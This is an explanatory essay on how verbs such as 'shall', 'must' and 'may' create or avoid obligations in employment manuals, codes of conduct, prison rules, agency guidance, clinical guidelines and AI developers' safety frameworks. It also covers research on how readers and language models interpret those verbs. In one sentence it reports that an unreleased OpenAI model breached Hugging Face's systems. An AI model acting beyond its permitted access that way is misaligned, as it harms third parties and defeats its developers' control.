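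The court relied on the setting instead. Employees had no other document setting out the terms of their jobs, and the company had prepared this one carefully and called it a Personnel Policy Manual. When superiors describe something as company policy, the court wrote, "they mean business". The manual also listed five ways a job could end, and dismissal without cause was not one of them. Many employees knew little about contracts, so the court considered what they would reasonably have expected rather than what the company had privately intended.

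A contract normally requires each side to give something. The court treated the manual as an offer that employees accepted by staying in their jobs when they were free to leave. It presumed that they had relied on the manual, so Woolley did not have to prove that he had stayed because of it. Someone who merely reads an AI developer's safety framework gives the company nothing comparable, so this reasoning would be hard to extend to the public. In a footnote, the court mentioned another theory, under which a promise can be binding if its author should have expected people to rely on it, people did rely on it, and justice requires enforcing it. The court did not decide whether this theory could apply to manuals.

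States disagreed at the time about whether manuals could be enforced as contracts. The New Jersey court acknowledged that most decisions elsewhere had gone against enforcement, and cited cases from Delaware, Indiana, Kansas, Montana and Nebraska, among others. Courts in Michigan, Minnesota, Arizona and Washington had been more receptive. According to an article cited in the opinion, at least 18 states recognised contracts based on manuals or similar assurances to some extent. The judges suspected that the split arose partly because some courts worried more about burdening employers and others about employees who had trusted an apparent commitment.

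### Disclaimers and the right to amend

The court also said that employers could avoid being bound by stating in a very prominent place that the manual contains no promises, that the company may change working conditions without anyone's agreement, and that it may fire anyone with or without good cause. The judges had seen only eight pages of Hoffmann-La Roche's manual, so they sent the case back for the trial court to examine the rest. A prominent disclaimer elsewhere in the manual could have cancelled the promise in those eight pages, even with every verb in them unchanged.

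A vague or hidden disclaimer may not work. The New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Personnel Manual Creating a Contract* (1997) has jurors decide whether a manual created a contract before they consider whether the employer broke it. A related instruction on unwritten policies requires no particular wording for a disclaimer, but it does require "straightforward terms". After a New Jersey appeals court scrutinised one company's code of conduct, Del Rossi's *Check Your Employment At-Will Disclaimers* urged employers to review their handbooks and codes periodically.

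Reserving a right to amend the policy protects an employer less than a disclaimer does. Hoffmann-La Roche could change its manual whenever it liked, which was an argument that the manual was not binding. The New Jersey Supreme Court answered that the company might just as easily have wanted to keep an important document up to date. It also noted that almost all the changes had favoured employees. The court had no doubt that employers can generally revise their manuals, but it left open whether they can do so when the change weakens a binding promise of job security.

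In a 1980 decision that the New Jersey court quoted at length, Michigan judges thought an employer's policies could count as a promise if they were "established and official at any given time", even if the employer could change them on its own. On that view, an organisation can change its policy for the future but has to follow the current version until it does. This would be a sensible way to read safety frameworks too, since developers also revise them on their own. However, it would give outsiders little protection against a developer that rewrites a rule the day before it would have applied.

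### Codes of conduct and disappointed shareholders

Shareholders who sue over a code of conduct usually claim that the company misled them, not that it broke a contract. Under American securities law, they must show that a statement was misleading and "material", meaning a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important when buying or selling shares. Courts use the term "puffery" for statements too general for anyone to rely on.

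In *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), shareholders sued because the company's chief executive had violated its code of ethics after publicly praising its high standards. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them. It treated the code as aspirational because the code described how people at the company ought to behave without implying that they always did.

The Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, reached a similar result in *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (2019). Cigna, a health insurer, had bought a company that sold plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Regulators sent Cigna more than 75 notices about compliance failures in 2014 and 2015, then barred it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Shareholders pointed to Cigna's code of ethics, in which an executive had written that "we have a responsibility to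 act with integrity in all we do".

That sentence states a duty very plainly and would pass the has-a-duty test almost without substitution. The court still called the code's statements a "textbook example" of puffery, because they were only general declarations that acting lawfully and with integrity was important.

The shareholders also relied on Cigna's annual reports, which said the company expected "to continue to allocate significant resources" to compliance. The court read this as showing that Cigna was still working to improve its compliance, rather than being confident that its efforts were fully effective. It also thought the reports' warnings about numerous and complex regulations suggested caution. It contrasted Cigna's wording with the prospectus of another company, Jinkosolar, which described the pollution-control equipment it had installed and its environmental teams "on duty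 24 hours". An earlier decision had allowed a claim based on those details.

Jinkosolar's statements described existing facts, so they could be false when the company published them. A forecast about resources is harder to prove false. This partly supports Zhu's decision to rank present-tense statements of practice above "will" when comparing safety frameworks. But Cigna's "we have a responsibility" is also in the present tense, so the tense helps only when the sentence describes something specific.

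Soon afterwards, the jewellery company Signet tried to extend Singh to bar all lawsuits over codes of conduct. Its code stated that it made employment decisions "solely" on merit, disciplined people who broke its standards and provided anonymous ways to report concerns. Nearly 200 employees had given statements in a separate dispute, some alleging that managers exchanged promotions for sex and that women who used the anonymous hotline suffered retaliation.

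In *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig* (2019), the Southern District of New York, a federal trial court, let the shareholders' claim continue because their allegations directly contradicted specific assurances in the company's code. The judge had already rejected claims based on vaguer passages about the importance of employees and of consumers' trust. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2019), the judge rejected the idea that *Singh* protects every statement in a code. The judge decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to support a claim.

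Signet later paid $240 million to settle, according to the lawyers Lightdale, Shapiro and Nguyen. The shareholders had also accused it of misrepresenting the health of its customer loans, so the code alone doesn't explain that sum. Lightdale and colleagues add that some courts since Singh have allowed claims even over boilerplate aspirations. Vague wording therefore may not protect a company.

Dorsey (2019), a law firm, observed that by comparing Cigna with Jinkosolar the court had in effect advised companies on how to describe their compliance policies. The advice favours general statements with caveats. Cigna had already dropped a sentence about having "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules from its next annual report, although the court attributed the change to uncertainty about health regulation. An AI developer that names the tests it runs before each release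 tells the public more than one that declares a commitment to safety, but shareholders can more easily prove its statement false.

### When prisoners' rights depended on "shall"

For about twelve years, American courts used words such as "shall" to help decide which constitutional rights prisoners had. The Constitution forbids states from taking away someone's liberty without due process, which means at least some fair procedure. Prisoners have already lost most of their liberty, so judges had to decide which further losses required due process.

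The emphasis on wording developed gradually. In 1974 the Supreme Court held that Nebraska prisoners had a protected interest in sentence reductions for good behaviour, because state law allowed officials to revoke them only for serious misconduct. Two years later it held that Massachusetts prisoners had no such interest in staying at a particular prison, where officials could transfer them for any reason or none. These decisions suggested that rights depended on how much choice the rules left to officials. In 1979 the Court apparently accepted that "shall" in a parole statute could give prisoners a legitimate expectation of release.

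*Hewitt v. Helms* (1983) made the test explicit. After a riot at a Pennsylvania prison, officials separated a prisoner named Helms from the others while they investigated. The state's rules allowed this on grounds such as "the need for control" or the threat of a serious disturbance. The same rules used "shall" for notifying the prisoner in writing, and "must" for releasing him from segregation within ten days if officials found no violation.

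The U.S. Supreme Court held that the repeated use of "shall", "will" or "must", together with the stated grounds for segregation, created a protected interest in staying with the other prisoners. Both were necessary, since procedures alone would not have limited the decision itself. Helms, the prisoner, still lost because the Court decided that the prison had already given him all the process he was due.

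The Court acknowledged that it would be "ironic" if states that wrote guidelines for their officials faced scrutiny from federal judges while states without guidelines escaped it. Pennsylvania's officials argued that segregation depends on predictions about danger, so the state had probably not meant to bind itself. The Court thought this was a strong argument but found the mandatory wording more persuasive.

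In a later U.S. Supreme Court case, *Kentucky Dept. of Corrections v. Thompson* (1989), prisoners claimed a protected interest in receiving visitors. They lost because the rules used "may" and let officials exclude a visitor whether or not one of the listed grounds applied. The Pennsylvania rules had also used "may" for the decision to segregate someone, but the Court had read their list of grounds as a limit on that power. The outcomes therefore depended on the structure of the rules as much as on their verbs.

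When the Fifth Circuit applied the test to a Louisiana statute, it called "shall" "the paradigmatic mandatory word". Prisoners elsewhere searched prison rules for similar wording. One claimed a right to lunch on a tray instead of in a sack, and another objected to a smaller cell without electrical outlets for a television.

Some of these claims succeeded. A federal appeals court found that a prisoner had a protected interest in receiving a paperback dictionary, because under a prison rule a prisoner "may receive any book" that didn't threaten security. The word "may" gave the choice to the prisoner, which limited what officials could do. A search for only "shall" and "must" would miss that limit.

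### Why the Supreme Court gave up the test

In August 1987 DeMont Conner, who was serving 30 years to life in a Hawaii prison, swore at an officer during a strip search. A disciplinary committee refused to let him call witnesses, found him guilty of misconduct and sent him to segregation for 30 days. Under the prison's rules, a finding of guilt "shall be made" when substantial evidence supports the charge. A federal appeals court inferred that the committee could not find him guilty without such evidence, so it held that he had a protected interest and was entitled to call witnesses.

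In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by five votes to four and abandoned the search for mandatory words. The majority gave two practical reasons. First, the *Hewitt* test discouraged officials from writing down how they would treat prisoners, because a state could avoid creating rights by having hardly any rules or by giving its staff unlimited discretion. Second, the test had drawn federal judges into the daily management of prisons, including disputes about lunches.

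The majority accepted that inferring a limit from "shall" could be "entirely sensible" in a statute that defines the public's rights, but prison rules are mainly instructions to staff on how to do their jobs. The Court replaced the wording test with one that required the prisoner to show an "atypical and significant hardship" compared with ordinary prison life. Conner's segregation did not qualify, partly because prisoners held apart for administrative reasons lived in much the same conditions.

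Justice Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stevens, would have protected Conner but agreed that his right should not depend on a prison's rulebook. If it did, she wrote, a state could escape responsibility because it barely controlled its guards, and liberty would vary from one prison to another. Seven of the nine justices thus rejected the wording of prison rules as the test.

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Souter, defended a narrower version of the mandatory-language test. He would have excluded trivial matters such as lunches and looked to the wording of the rules when a loss was neither obviously serious nor obviously minor. He argued that judges can usually tell fairly easily and objectively whether a rule limits an official's choice, while "atypical" hardship is vague. He also thought that officials are more likely to write firm rules about things that matter to prisoners. That is a good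 reason to treat mandatory words as evidence, but officials would still have an incentive to avoid them.

The majority named no state that had deleted or softened its rules because of Hewitt, so the opinion is better evidence that the incentive existed than that states acted on it. The Court also noted that prison managers need firm rules to control their own staff, and this need would have limited how far they could delete or soften them. The incentive is easy to believe, because if "shall" gives outsiders a way to sue and "may" doesn't, a cautious lawyer will recommend "may" wherever the organisation can manage with it.

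The courts in Woolley and Sandin treated an organisation's instructions to its own staff differently. In Woolley, the New Jersey court thought employees could enforce procedures addressed to their managers, but in Sandin the Supreme Court did not let a prisoner base a constitutional right on procedures addressed to a disciplinary committee. One reason may be that Hoffmann-La Roche gained from its employees' belief that their jobs were secure, while the Hawaii prison had not offered its rules as an inducement. AI developers write safety frameworks partly to instruct staff and partly to reassure the public, so the frameworks can arguably be compared to the procedures in either case. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids the question for large developers by requiring them to comply with the frameworks they publish.

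### Agency guidance without "shall"

The US government later told its agencies to avoid mandatory verbs in certain guidance documents, which explain how an agency interprets the law or plans to enforce it. Agencies can issue guidance without the public comment period that a binding rule normally requires, so they can be tempted to put new requirements in it. Between 1999 and 2002, federal courts struck down three guidance documents, on workplace safety, emissions monitoring and toxic chemicals, because they were really binding rules.

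The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Final Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices* (2007) cites those decisions among its reasons for new drafting requirements for "significant" guidance, such as a document likely to affect the economy by $100 million a year. In such guidance, agencies may use words such as "shall" and "must" only to describe an existing legal requirement or to address their own staff. In the proposed version, OMB had also told agencies to avoid "unwarranted binding language", according to American City and County's *OMB Releases Good Guidance Practices*.

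In significant guidance, "must" has much the same meaning as in an ISO standard, where it refers to a requirement from outside the document. A business that finds "must" in such guidance can look for the statute or regulation behind it, and has good grounds to complain if there isn't one.

Changing the verb doesn't necessarily change how an agency behaves. The Office of Management and Budget notes that a new policy an agency treats as binding has to go through public comment, whatever the agency calls it. If inspectors reject every application that departs from a "should", a court could still decide that the agency has made a rule. The restriction on "must" also makes "should" harder to interpret, because a business can't tell from the word alone whether the agency is giving advice or would have written "must" if allowed.

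## Do readers and software rank these words as drafters do?

People who read a policy usually don't know which drafting convention the writer followed, if any. Researchers have measured how readers interpret the verbs, mainly in medicine, where guidelines recommend treatments with different degrees of firmness. Readers agree closely on what "must" means but much less on weaker words such as "should". Many programs that search documents for duties rely on the verb, so they fail to identify who has to act and sometimes whether anyone has to.

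### How much obligation readers see

In an online survey, 445 of the 1,332 people who had registered for the 2008 conference of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality rated 12 verbs and phrases that often appear in clinical guidelines. They read recommendations for an invented clinical case and moved a slider between 0 (no obligation) and 100 (full obligation) to show how much obligation they thought the authors intended.

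"Must" had a median rating of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. The other nine terms fell in between, and people disagreed about them so much that the ranges for different terms overlapped.

Drafters would expect this order, but the rating for "may" might surprise them. Drafting experts agree that "may" only grants a choice, which would put its rating close to 0. Readers probably reasoned that a guideline's writers wouldn't mention a treatment unless they thought it worth considering. In a contract, "may" doesn't have this implication, since a clause that lets a tenant end the lease early doesn't suggest that the tenant should.

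More than half of the respondents (57%) had experience in developing guidelines and only 30% provided healthcare, so they were not typical readers. Because even they disagreed about the middle terms, less experienced readers presumably disagree at least as much. A scale from "must" down to "may", such as the one Zhu used for AI developers' commitments, is therefore probably least reliable in the middle.

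### Writers and readers of the same guidelines

*Obligation of guideline recommendations*, by Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues, compared writers with readers more directly. The survey, conducted in German, asked 136 guideline developers to rate 13 terms from 0 to 100. The developers had worked on an average of about four guidelines each. Their ratings differed clearly from those of guideline users in an earlier survey for five of the terms.

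| German term | English equivalent | Developers' rating compared with users' |
|---|---|---|
| soll | shall | 8.7 points higher |
| muss | must | 2.9 points lower |
| darf nicht | must not | 5.8 points lower |
| sollte nicht | should not | 6.6 points lower |
| kann nicht empfohlen werden | cannot be recommended | 9.4 points lower |

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, and Weberschock and colleagues conclude that developers and users see the terms in much the same way. The exception is "soll", in which users saw less obligation than developers did. The researchers attribute the differences to the developers' knowledge of how to formulate recommendations. A doctor who hasn't learned the convention for "soll" may therefore treat a strong recommendation as a weaker one.

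An average can also hide a lot of disagreement among readers. An earlier German pilot survey found large variation in how people rated "soll" and the weaker "sollte". It also found that people were prone to misread negative recommendations by skipping "nicht" ("not"), which reverses the advice. None of these German findings apply exactly to English, where "shall" and "should" have a different history and different alternatives.

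*Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries to find out what doctors would do after reading a recommendation. The survey used whole recommendations, either strong or weak, rather than single verbs.

| Recommendation | Would follow it for every eligible patient | Would follow it only for selected patients | Would only consider it |
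|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for a treatment | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| Weak, for a treatment | 9% | 47% | 44% |
| Strong, against a treatment | 89% | 3% | 8% |
| Weak, against a treatment | 40% | 25% | 34% |

After a strong recommendation for a treatment, respondents would on average give it to 88 of 100 eligible patients. After a weak one, the average was 46, but the answers varied widely and a quarter of respondents felt unable to give a number. Only 9% would treat everyone after a weak recommendation in favour, but 40% would treat no one after a weak recommendation against. Some doctors apparently take even weak advice against a treatment as a reason to avoid it altogether.

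### Would different words help?

Familiar modal verbs can communicate a difference better than a technical convention. Griebenow and colleagues also asked their respondents to compare three sentences saying that a drug "causes" longer life, "is associated with" longer life, or "could" lengthen life. Some medical editors use "associated with" to signal weaker evidence, from studies that didn't assign treatments at random. Only 48.5% ranked "associated with" below "causes", while 87.3% recognised the intended difference with "could".

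Words that separate strong advice from weak advice are harder to find. In *"Might" or "suggest"?*, researchers randomly assigned medical residents in Canada and the United States to one of three pairs of wordings: "clinicians should" and "clinicians might", "we recommend" and "we suggest", or "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". Each resident chose a course of action for an imaginary patient. No pair was clearly better than the others.

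Readers also can't learn a convention that writers don't follow. *Wording of American Urological Association Guideline Recommendations Does Not Signal the Strength* examined the modal verbs and main verbs in 754 recommendations from 18 of the association's guidelines, and concluded that a doctor couldn't infer the strength of a recommendation from its wording. Courts face the same problem when drafters use "shall" for several purposes in one document.

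Readers sometimes disagree about the main verb. *To neutrally offer or strongly recommend?* reports how Norwegian general practitioners discussed a guideline on testing pregnant women for diabetes. One doctor pointed out that the guideline's word was "offer", not "recommend", so his job was to let the patient know she could have the test. Another thought women should have it unless they were very young or very thin. Both could agree that the guideline required something of them and still act differently.

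### "May" and "as appropriate"

Qualifiers cause similar trouble. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* gives the example of a treatment that doctors should offer "if clinically appropriate", which is little help to a doctor who doesn't know when it is appropriate. The article cites research by Grol and colleagues, who found that Dutch general practitioners followed clear recommendations 67% of the time and vague ones 35%.

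That comparison doesn't prove that vague wording lowers compliance, because authors may write vaguely about the hardest cases, and it is harder to judge whether someone has followed vague advice. But the article describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Given descriptions of patients with back pain, doctors ordered more appropriate diagnostic tests, and fewer inappropriate ones, with specific guidelines than with vague ones.

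Companies use many of the same qualifiers in privacy policies. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016) developed a method for scoring how vague a policy is, based on 40 terms that experts had found in 15 policies. They sorted the terms into four groups:

- conditions, such as "as needed" and "appropriate"
- generalisations, such as "typically" and "often"
- modal terms, such as "may", "might" and "likely"
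- quantities, such as "some" and "including but not limited to"

Vague statements about what a company does with people's data affect how much privacy risk readers perceive, as Bhatia and other researchers showed, according to *Going Against the (Appropriate) Flow*. *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception* (Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues, 2016) warns that such wording can confuse or mislead users.

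In guidelines, "may" describes a choice that the reader has, as in "clinicians may prescribe the drug", but in these policies it describes a choice that the company has kept for itself. A cautious customer who reads "we may share your location" will assume that the company does share it.

Laws that require disclosure don't necessarily make privacy policies clear. A review of the policies of 95 popular websites found that businesses interpreted the definitions in California's privacy law considerably differently. A survey of 364 Californian consumers found that this variation affected how well people understood the policies. The researchers partly blamed vagueness in the law itself.

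### One "shall" for two parties

Software that summarises a contract has to work out what a sentence means for each party, which human readers often do without noticing. In "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord", "shall" gives the tenant a duty and the landlord an entitlement. Labelling the sentence "obligation" doesn't help the landlord, because it leaves out the entitlement.

Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022), in *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, built a dataset called LexDeMod to train programs for this task. They took about 7,000 sentences from 23 leases that companies had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Paid workers read each sentence from the point of view of one party and chose any labels that applied:

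- obligation
- entitlement
- prohibition
- permission
- no obligation
- no entitlement

Workers could also choose "none", and they marked the words that led them to each label. If a sentence named both the tenant and the landlord, workers labelled it separately for each.

The workers had to pass a test, and three of them did most of the labelling. On sentences that all three labelled, their agreement was 0.65 for the categories and 0.71 for the relevant words, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Sancheti and colleagues reasonably call this substantial for a difficult task, but three trained people with a fixed list of categories still sometimes disagreed about what a lease required.

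"Shall" made up 44.6% of the marked expressions. It appeared with obligations, entitlements and phrases that deny a duty, such as "shall not be liable". About a fifth of the marked expressions contained no modal verb. For example, "Tenant agrees to pay the rent" and "Landlord is responsible for maintaining" the building both impose duties.

The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the labels. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 100.

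| Method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rules that look for listed words and their grammatical subjects | 48.8 |
| Best language model, without specifying the party | 57.5 |
| Best language model, with the party specified | 77.9 |
| The same model with the party and the marked words, but not the full sentence | 84.2 |
| The same model with the party, the marked words and the full sentence | 92.4 |

About 80% of the labels that the word rules assigned were correct, but the rules missed more than half of the labels they should have assigned. No practical list could cover all 383 expressions that the workers marked. The best model, RoBERTa-large, is tiny by current standards, so today's models would probably score higher.

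Specifying the party raised the model's score by about 20 points, so a program needs to be told whose duties to identify. The marked words carry much of the meaning, but including the rest of the sentence added another 8 points. Permissions were the easiest category to identify, because contracts nearly always express them with "may". Prohibitions were among the hardest, because the negative word can be far from the verb, as in "neither lessor nor lessee may".

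The models did worse on other kinds of contract. The best one scored 68.9 on rental agreements but 48.3 on employment contracts. Replacing the parties' names with random labels during training raised the employment score to 65.4, so part of the problem was that the model had learned about tenants and landlords instead of parties in general.

LexDeMod also leaves out about a quarter of each contract, because Sancheti and colleagues used only sentences that name a party. Their example of an omitted sentence says that a monthly tenancy "shall be subject to" the other terms. They classify it as a rule, and Adams would call it language of policy. Leaving out such sentences removes many false imperatives, so a program that reads a whole contract has a harder task than these scores suggest.

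Training data can contain almost no modal verbs. Ichida and Meneguzzi (2021), in *Detecting Logical Relation In Contract Clauses*, trained a model to recognise when one sentence contradicts another, as "must pay" and "must not pay" do. They used 570,000 pairs of present-tense sentences describing everyday scenes, such as a football match, and acknowledge that this is a substantial limitation for contracts.

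### When "must" makes a language model see a duty

Language models that can follow instructions don't need a list of words, but they can still rely too much on the verb. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) took everyday sentences that describe no duty, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", and made a second version of each by adding "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". They then asked several models to judge from context and meaning whether each sentence was deontic, answering 1 for yes or 0 for no.

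| Model | Labelled deontic without the added words | Labelled deontic with them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma 9B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen 7B | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 54% |

The effect is very large, but some of these answers may not be wrong. Linguists could reasonably call "I must say goodbye to my kids" deontic, since it presents the act as something the speaker has to do. The models may have been classifying the sentence's grammar, while the researchers meant moral or legal duties.

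Park and colleagues partly addressed this by changing the question. The pattern remained when they asked whether the sentence was "an obligation". When they asked whether it mandated compliance in all cases, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and a third model gave almost no positive answers for the everyday sentences. Other models still gave more positive answers when the sentence contained a word such as "must". The result depends on the model and the question, so someone using a model to find duties should define what counts as a duty.

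The labels also didn't put the verbs in the order a linguist might expect. Bybee, for example, treats "have to" as stronger than "should", but across the models, everyday sentences with "have to" received a positive label 64% of the time, compared with 79% for "should", 83% for "ought to" and 86% for "must". These percentages measure how often a model detected an obligation, not its strength, but they are still a reason not to rank verbs by such labels.

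People also respond to "must". The researchers asked 100 university-educated participants to rate sentences with and without the word, from 1 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation). "Must" raised the average from 1.90 to 3.33 for everyday sentences, and from 3.11 to 4.17 for sentences about someone's role, such as a dog walker making sure that dogs get outside. People therefore saw some duty in the dog walker's role even without "must".

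GPT-4o's average rating for everyday sentences rose from 0.10 to 4.90, more than three times the rise in the participants' ratings. The comparison is rough, because the model evidently used a scale that started at 0 and the participants saw only five pairs of sentences. But the difference is large enough to show that the verb affected the model's ratings more than people's.

Better instructions reduced the problem. In a further test on everyday sentences containing the verbs, the models labelled an average of 88% as deontic. This fell to 41% when the prompt included four worked examples, two with a duty and two without, and to 28% when it also asked for reasoning. The models still recognised about 95% of the sentences about people's roles as deontic, so they had not simply started to answer "no" more often.

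The verb's effect on a label also may not carry over to decisions. In 110 other scenarios, something prevented a person from meeting an obligation. For example, a volunteer had promised to help at a food bank but had a family emergency that day. The researchers asked whether the person still had to comply. Adding "must" changed the answers only a little, and not consistently in either direction.

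### Counting obligation words

Researchers who compare very large collections of text often count words instead of interpreting sentences. A program counts each word on a chosen list and divides by the length of the text. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find out whether language models write about obligation as people do. Its main list contained "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to".

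The table shows how often the listed words appeared per 10,000 words in human texts and in texts that models produced for the same kinds of task.

| Type of text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives from news articles | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Short fiction | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |

These comparisons tested GPT-4o and earlier versions of ChatGPT. Given the same fiction prompts as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the words at a rate of 9.7, also far below the human rate. In a separate collection of personal advice and moral judgements, people used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them between 13.0 and 33.5 times.

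In the narratives and answers, people used "have to" about three times as often as the models did and also used "should" more often. The models used "must" slightly more, at 3.4 per 10,000 words compared with 2.5 for people. Hart and colleagues think this is because models learn mostly from formal, edited prose, in which "must" is more typical than "have to". They acknowledge that later training, which teaches models to give measured advice, may also contribute.

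Readers of guidelines rate "must" as much more binding than similar verbs. The research didn't cover contracts or company policies, but someone who asks a model to redraft a policy should still check that it hasn't replaced one of these verbs with another.

### What a word count misses

A count treats every use of a word as equal. Suppose that a program counts "shall", "must", "will" and "should" in these invented sentences.

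| Sentence | Words counted | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor must be faulty. | 1 | A conclusion |
| Demand will grow next year. | 1 | A prediction |
| Acme shall have no obligation to publish the report. | 1 | No duty |
| Acme must notify customers where appropriate. | 1 | A duty, but Acme can largely decide when it applies |
| Acme is responsible for testing each product before release. | 0 | A firm duty |

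The program finds four obligation words, but only one of them imposes a duty, and that duty is loose. The program also misses the firmest duty.

These mistakes also occur in real texts. Hart and colleagues illustrate the language of obligation with a human story about a mother who fears that her daughter is turning into a Disney princess. One of their examples, "must be a witch", expresses a conclusion about someone rather than a duty. They recognise the general problem and say that their counts measure which words writers use, not how many obligations they express.

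A longer list helps with some errors but introduces others. Adding "agrees to" and "is responsible for" would catch more duties in leases, but "is responsible for" can also assign blame for a past event. Reidenberg and colleagues' list includes qualifiers such as "as needed", but simply counting its terms would treat "we may sell your data" and "you may delete your data" alike, although the choice belongs to the company in the first and the customer in the second.

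The list also has to suit the type of document. Hart and colleagues left out "shall" and "will", which makes sense for stories and school essays. But in a contract that follows Adams's scheme, their list would miss every duty that "shall" imposes on a party.

Counting these words is much more reliable for comparing large collections than for judging a single document, because many errors average out if both collections contain similar kinds of text. The human text had the higher rate of obligation words in only 55% of story pairs and 57% of essay pairs, even though the overall difference was large. Many short texts contained none of the words, and a minority of human writers who used them heavily accounted for most of the gap.

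## What do the verbs in AI developers' safety frameworks commit them to?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their safety frameworks in ordinary company prose, often mixing "will", "expect", "aim" and "may" on one page. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current in a page update on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April.

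OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers Californian and European requirements, while its *Preparedness Framework*, from 2025, describes the company's own approach. In August 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote "We will evolve our Preparedness Framework" but gave no date.

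Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines its verbs. Anthropic has clarified other wording in its policy. Readers noticed that a passage about AI doubling the rate of progress could refer either to AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) then rewrote it to mean only the first, and a footnote now gives a numerical example, but no such footnote explains "will". Instead, the duties of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for implementing the policy, include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". An outsider who disagrees with the officer's reading of a verb cannot cite a drafting convention to support their own.

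The titles also do little to show whether the documents are binding. Of the twelve that METR listed in December 2025, nine had "framework" in the title, two had "policy" and one had "risk assessment". The judges in Woolley gave weight to the word "policy", but Anthropic opens its policy by calling it "our voluntary framework". "Voluntary" is ambiguous too, because although nobody made Anthropic adopt the policy in 2023, people still have to keep promises they make voluntarily.

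### "Will", "expect", "aim" and "should" in Anthropic's policy

The first part of Anthropic's policy is built around a three-column table. The left column describes a dangerous capability, such as helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. The middle column gives Anthropic's own plans for dealing with it, and the right column describes what every leading developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the right column unilaterally, because the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while careless ones continued.

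In the row on chemical and biological weapons, the middle column begins "We will maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections". ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards that Anthropic already uses, including software that blocks dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. The commitment is fairly firm because it identifies who acts, the act is within Anthropic's control, and the existing protections provide a baseline. But Anthropic adds that "Specifics may change", so proving a breach would require showing that the protections as a whole had become weaker, not just that one measure had been discontinued.

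The same cell then switches to "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column", and Anthropic explains that it can't offer guarantees against attackers who keep adapting. The criteria require a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing a model. Whether such an argument is sound depends partly on what attackers can do, so it is reasonable to forecast this rather than promise it. But Anthropic controls whether it writes the argument, and could have promised to do so. It comes close elsewhere by committing to discuss in its regular Risk Reports, where relevant, whether it believes it is meeting these standards.

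Anthropic uses "aim" where it wants more freedom. It "will aim to minimize redactions" in the public versions of its Risk Reports. It also "will disclose the existence of each redaction" and "aim to give a brief justification". A reader can check whether Anthropic disclosed a redaction, but can't hold it to giving a justification. Anthropic notes that many of the reasons will have to be very general, for instance because a detailed one could reveal what was redacted, but it could still have promised at least a general reason every time.

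In its passage on outside review, Anthropic uses "will" for both a loose aim and a firm minimum. It "will work toward a practice of seeking" comprehensive public reviews of its Risk Reports, and explains that no well-established organisations or procedures for them exist yet. It also commits to at least one full review whenever a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and is too heavily redacted for readers of the public version to assess its conclusions. Only this minimum specifies when a review has to take place.

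The right column uses "should" for its main recommendations, as in "A frontier developer should make a strong argument". Anthropic is a frontier developer, so this recommendation applies to it too, but Anthropic does not commit to following it unconditionally. Bradner's SHOULD is stronger because an implementer who departs from it needs a valid reason in the particular case, whereas Anthropic gives its reason in advance for departing from any of the recommendations.

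However, Anthropic also uses "should" about itself. If it changes its safeguards after describing them in a Risk Report, it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The neighbouring sentences about its own conduct use "will". In an ISO standard the switch would change a requirement into a recommendation, but here readers can't tell whether Anthropic chose the weaker verb deliberately or a drafter just varied the wording.

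"Will" can introduce a duty that is easy to meet. Anthropic says it will "keep our future practices in line with this description" of its safeguards or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". Doing either fulfils the commitment, so Anthropic has a duty to report noteworthy changes, which is useful to outsiders, but no duty to keep the safeguards as described.

Anthropic's firmest sentences are about reports, reviews and staff. It says it will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, share the unredacted version with at least 200 employees, and about once a year commission an outside review of its compliance with the policy's main procedures. It introduces the governance measures with "We commit to the following".

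A commitment that gives a specific number makes even small lapses visible, which a promise to evaluate models "regularly" would not. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days past the three-month interval set in its first policy. It listed this among the cases in which it had not met "the full letter of its requirements".

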